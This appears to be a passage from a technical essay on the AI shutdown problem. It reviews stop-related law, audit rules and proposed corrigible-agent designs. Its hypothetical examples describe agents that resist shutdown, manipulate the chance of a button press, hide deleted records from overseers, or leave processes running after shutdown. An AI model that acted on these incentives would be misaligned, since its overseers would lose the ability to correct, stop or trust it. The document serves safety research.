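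In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined forty legal and policy instruments on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may resume. He also had two language models from different laboratories classify about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained. Language models often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is a weaker check than it may seem. Perez proposes, among other things, an enforceable right for regulators and independent evaluators to see the evidence behind a decision to stop. A validator of a shutdown predictor would need the same access.

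Illinois comes closest to requiring an outside validator. From January 2028, large developers of frontier models must hire an independent auditor every year to assess their compliance with the law and their internal controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor needs technical expertise in AI safety. Under the terms described by McDermott in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor's only financial interest in the developer may be a fee that doesn't depend on the result. Developers must provide unredacted materials, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

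These conditions address the motive and access problems in the table of candidates, but leave two gaps. The audit concerns compliance, so an auditor would probably examine a shutdown predictor only if the developer had included it in its published safety framework. DLA Piper (2026) also notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, although developers must keep it for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards. By contrast, Latham & Watkins notes that California and New York require developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks, but not to commission an audit.

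Banking has a longer tradition of having people check models they did not build. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011 and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) lists validation and monitoring among its principles, and RegAlert's summary, *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), highlights "effective independent challenge". Independent challenge would also be useful for a shutdown predictor, because it gives someone other than the developer the job of disputing the forecast.

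However, RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the regulators as stating that the guidance sets no enforceable standards. Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, by the consultancy Patomak, reports that the guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI. A predictor that uses a language model to constrain an agent would therefore probably fall outside it. According to KPMG, the regulators plan to ask for information about such systems, but a bank that adopted a shutdown predictor now would have to set its own standard for validating it.

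## Are there ways to get a baseline without predicting overseers?

A shutdown predictor needs thousands of staged decisions, an outside tester and regular replacement. Several researchers have designed agents that would not need one. Like path-specific objectives, most of these designs try to remove the agent's reason to interfere. Each still depends on its own estimate or assumption, which may or may not be easier to get right.

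### Treating the button as fixed

John Wentworth and David Lorell propose an agent made of two decision-making subagents, one that pursues the task and one that pursues shutdown. The agent acts once, observes whether anyone has pressed the shutdown button, and acts again. It takes an action only if both subagents agree on it. Otherwise, it takes a default action that its developers chose in advance.

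Each subagent plans as if the button's state were already settled. If $u_1$ is the value of the task and $u_2$ the value of shutdown, the subagents maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[u_1 \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{unpressed})] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[u_2 \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{pressed})]$$

As in the definition of the baseline, "do" marks something set from outside. The task subagent assumes that nobody will press the button, so it gains nothing by preventing a press. The shutdown subagent assumes that somebody will, so it gains nothing by causing one. They can also agree that each gives up control in the case it considers impossible. The agent then works if nobody has pressed the button and shuts down if somebody has, without using the probability of a press.

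The assumption about the button is essential. A.H. (2024), in *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem*, left it out and had the agent maximise the product of the two goals' scores. This agent obeys a press, because disobeying makes the product zero. Before any press, however, its expected score is

$$p\,v_B + (1-p)\,v_N$$

where $p$ is the chance of a press, $v_B$ is the score if it happens and $v_N$ the score if it does not. Unless the two scores are equal, the agent gains by changing $p$. If $v_B = 0.30$ and $v_N = 0.60$, cutting the chance of a press from 0.40 to 0.02 raises the expected score from 0.48 to 0.59. Wentworth replied to A.H. that fixing the button in each subagent's calculation is what removes this incentive.

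Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the default action is a problem. If the default is to do nothing, which is the obvious choice, the shutdown subagent may be satisfied with an idle agent and veto everything else, so the agent would never start work. If the default is to carry on working, the task subagent has the advantage. For example, if the agent that deleted 200 customer records would by default finish the transfer without mentioning the deletion, the task subagent could insist on silence. Choosing a default is therefore much like choosing the reference behaviour for a baseline.

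The agent also has no reason to keep the button working. It would not break the button to avoid a shutdown, but it might do so by accident while doing something else, and neither subagent would object. An accurate shutdown constraint would forbid even accidental breakage, because it concerns effects rather than motives. Similarly, the agent has no motive to hide the lost records from its overseers or to report them.

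### Training on stop decisions set from outside

A forum post from 2021, *Stop button*, applies a similar idea to training. Its goal for the agent, as restated in a follow-up, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, is

$$U = B_s + V_f$$

Here $B_s$ measures whether the button works and the agent stops, assuming people want to stop it. $V_f$ is the value of the task, assuming they do not.

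Developers would train the agent in a simulated world with two versions. In one, a person wants to stop the agent, and the agent earns reward if the stop succeeds. In the other, nobody wants to stop it, and it earns reward for doing the task. An agent that locks its shutdown button away does badly in the first version. Reassuring people doesn't help in either version, because the developers have set what people want. The agent learns to act as if the chance that it should stop were fixed at 50%.

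The simulation needs to show how people behave once they want to stop the agent, but it does not need to predict when they would want to. *Stop button* suggests linking a model of the physical world to a separate, swappable model of people. The simulated people must act much as real ones do, or the agent may respond only to unnatural requests. Modeling this behavior seems easier than estimating a baseline, because developers can watch people try to stop an agent and do not need accurate probabilities.

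The post lists several flaws. The agent might obsessively monitor people for signs that they want to press the button. It might also start a process that continues after the agent shuts down. In one example, the agent shuts down on request, but its drones then kill everyone and turn the world into paperclips. That outcome still scores high on both parts of the goal.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote an early paper on the shutdown problem, raised a more basic objection in the comments. In training, whether people want to stop the agent never depends on its actions, but in real life it does, so good behaviour learned in training may not carry over. In the earlier example, real overseers stop the agent with probability 0.40 after a full report and 0.08 after silence. Over 25 episodes of each, that is about ten stops after full reports and two after silence, so a capable agent could soon notice the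 difference. Soares also suggested that an agent might frighten people on purpose to find out whether this changes what they want.

The author replied that developers would let the agent's behaviour play out before setting what people want. Training would then discourage an agent from building a locked lair even where people had good reason to object to it. But the follow-up accepts that the real world lies outside the training distribution. The proposal therefore avoids distribution shift in a predictor but not in the agent, where it may be harder to detect. Developers can compare a predictor's forecasts with real decisions at any time, but an agent that has learned the wrong lesson may behave well until it has something to gain.

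### Removing the preference for a longer run

Thornley's theorem shows why agents with ordinary preferences tend to interfere with their off switch. Thornley proposes instead that an agent may prefer one trajectory (a complete possible run of the agent, up to shutdown) to another only if both are the same length. The agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, which Thornley defines as choosing between them at random.

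Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between shorter and longer runs would not resist shutdown at random, because a capable agent never treats any run length as certain or impossible. It chooses between options that make each length more or less likely. Someone who has no preference among several ice-cream flavours will not pay the seller to rig a random draw, and the agent likewise will not give anything up to change the odds of a longer run.

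In his example, an agent wants only to make paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes a longer run much more likely.

| Option | If shut down early | If shut down later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent compares the averages and resists. Thornley's agent compares the options at each length separately, and allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip at both lengths, so it allows shutdown. The agent does not need to estimate how likely shutdown is. Developers also do not have to define interference. Thornley considers this a major advantage because the line between manipulating users and satisfying them depends on complex human preferences.

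The argument requires that resisting shutdown take resources away from the agent's goal. Thornley thinks it almost always does, since resistance uses time or computing power. One exception is accidental resistance, such as building a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button. He recommends having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

Concealment is a more awkward exception, because writing a full report takes effort. An agent that cares only about the database transfer would stay silent whatever its attitude to shutdown. But Thornley's preferences would make that silence much easier to correct. Suppose finishing the job is worth 100 points, and a full report lowers the chance of finishing from 92% to 60%. An ordinary agent would need a reward of more than 32 points to report, while an agent that ignores the odds of shutdown would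 need only enough to cover the effort of writing.

Thorstad objects that these preferences cost too much in performance. He discusses an experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid. The agents could press a button that made the game longer. Training rewarded them for varying the length of their games, and they learned to do this while collecting nearly as many coins as possible for each length. The measure of usefulness was

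$$\sum_{l} P(L=l)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[C \mid L=l]}{\mathbb{E}^{*}[C \mid L=l]}$$

where $L$ is the length of the game, $C$ is the number of coins collected, and the star marks the best possible result for that length. An agent can get full marks on this measure and still collect few coins. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100, an ordinary agent plays the long game and collects 100. An agent that chooses each length half the time averages 50.5, and the gap grows without limit as the long game becomes more valuable.

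Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you go to jail, you would rather have kept the money, so you should not pay. The argument fails because not paying makes jail more likely.

The coin game probably exaggerates the drawback for capable agents because, by Thornley's argument, they would not choose run lengths at random. But they would still give up nothing to make a longer run more likely. For example, if a power cut counted as the end of its run, an agent moving a database would not spend a minute protecting itself from one. This is tolerable where people or other software can provide the protection.

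### Ranking the off switch above the task

Aran Nayebi's design in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five separate scores. From most to least important, they cover deferring to people (proposing an action and waiting for approval), preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The agent adds the scores with weights that fall steeply from first to last.

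The score for preserving the switch is

$$U_2 = -\,\big|\,P_{\text{before}}(\text{switch works}) - P_{\text{after}}(\text{switch works})\,\big|$$

Both probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, one before it acts and one after. The score does not depend on whether anyone would use the switch, so it requires no forecast of the overseers. Developers can also check these beliefs by testing the switch, which is much easier than staging decisions. But the score still has a baseline, the agent's belief just before acting. An agent that wrongly believes a damaged switch still works receives no penalty. The score also does not change if the agent persuades its overseers not to use a working switch.

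For tasks with many steps, the paper adds a measure of lost control, $L$, which runs from 0 to 1. An action $a$ must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{t+1} \mid a] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[L_{t+1} \mid \text{do nothing}]$$

This rule's explicit baseline is inaction from the current step, which would again let the agent stay silent about the lost records. The rule also has no tolerance, so if doing nothing doesn't put control at risk, it forbids every action that does, however slightly. Designers have to assign a risk to each action in advance, so they again need the list of possible tricks that a constraint on probabilities was meant to avoid.

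The truthfulness score does not prevent silence either. It requires only that every statement the agent makes be true, so an agent that says nothing gets full marks. The design depends on people to catch such problems when they approve each action. Its proof that people benefit overall assumes that overseers meet Carey and Everitt's standard of vigilance. Anthropic's testers fell well short of that standard, approving most of the dangerous commands they saw.

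The paper's guarantee for learned scores also weakens very quickly over time. The bound on the chance of a violation is proportional to the error in the scores multiplied by

$$\frac{\gamma^{-T} - 1}{\gamma^{-1} - 1}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later compared with an immediate one. The proof requires every safety margin to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is at least the sum of the four safety weights. The smallest margin is less than the smallest of those weights, so this is possible only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the multiplier is about 11,000 for five steps and 1.1 billion for ten. The theorem therefore offers little assurance for an agent that plans ahead over a long task, although ranking safety above the task may still work in practice.

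### What each approach has to get right

Developers could combine some of these designs with a shutdown predictor. An agent with Thornley's preferences would gain little from avoiding a shutdown that the predictor missed, so training should be less likely to teach it to exploit the predictor's errors. The constraint could also catch interference that the agent can carry out without giving anything up. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

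| Approach | What must be estimated | By whom | What an error permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen shutdown predictor | The chance that overseers would stop a non-interfering agent | A separate model trained on overseers' decisions | Concealment, up to the size of the underestimate |
| Two subagents | Whether a plan is better than the default for both goals | The subagents, using a default that developers choose | An agent that never works, or one that keeps to a harmful default |
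| Stop decisions set from outside | How people act when they want to stop the agent | Developers, through a simulation | Resistance to real people who react to the agent |
| No preference about length | Whether the agent's indifference persists outside training | Developers, by testing its choices | Paying to avoid shutdown |
| Ranked safety scores | Whether the switch works, and how much control each action costs | The agent for the switch, designers for the risk of each action | Gradual loss of control that the scores do not register |
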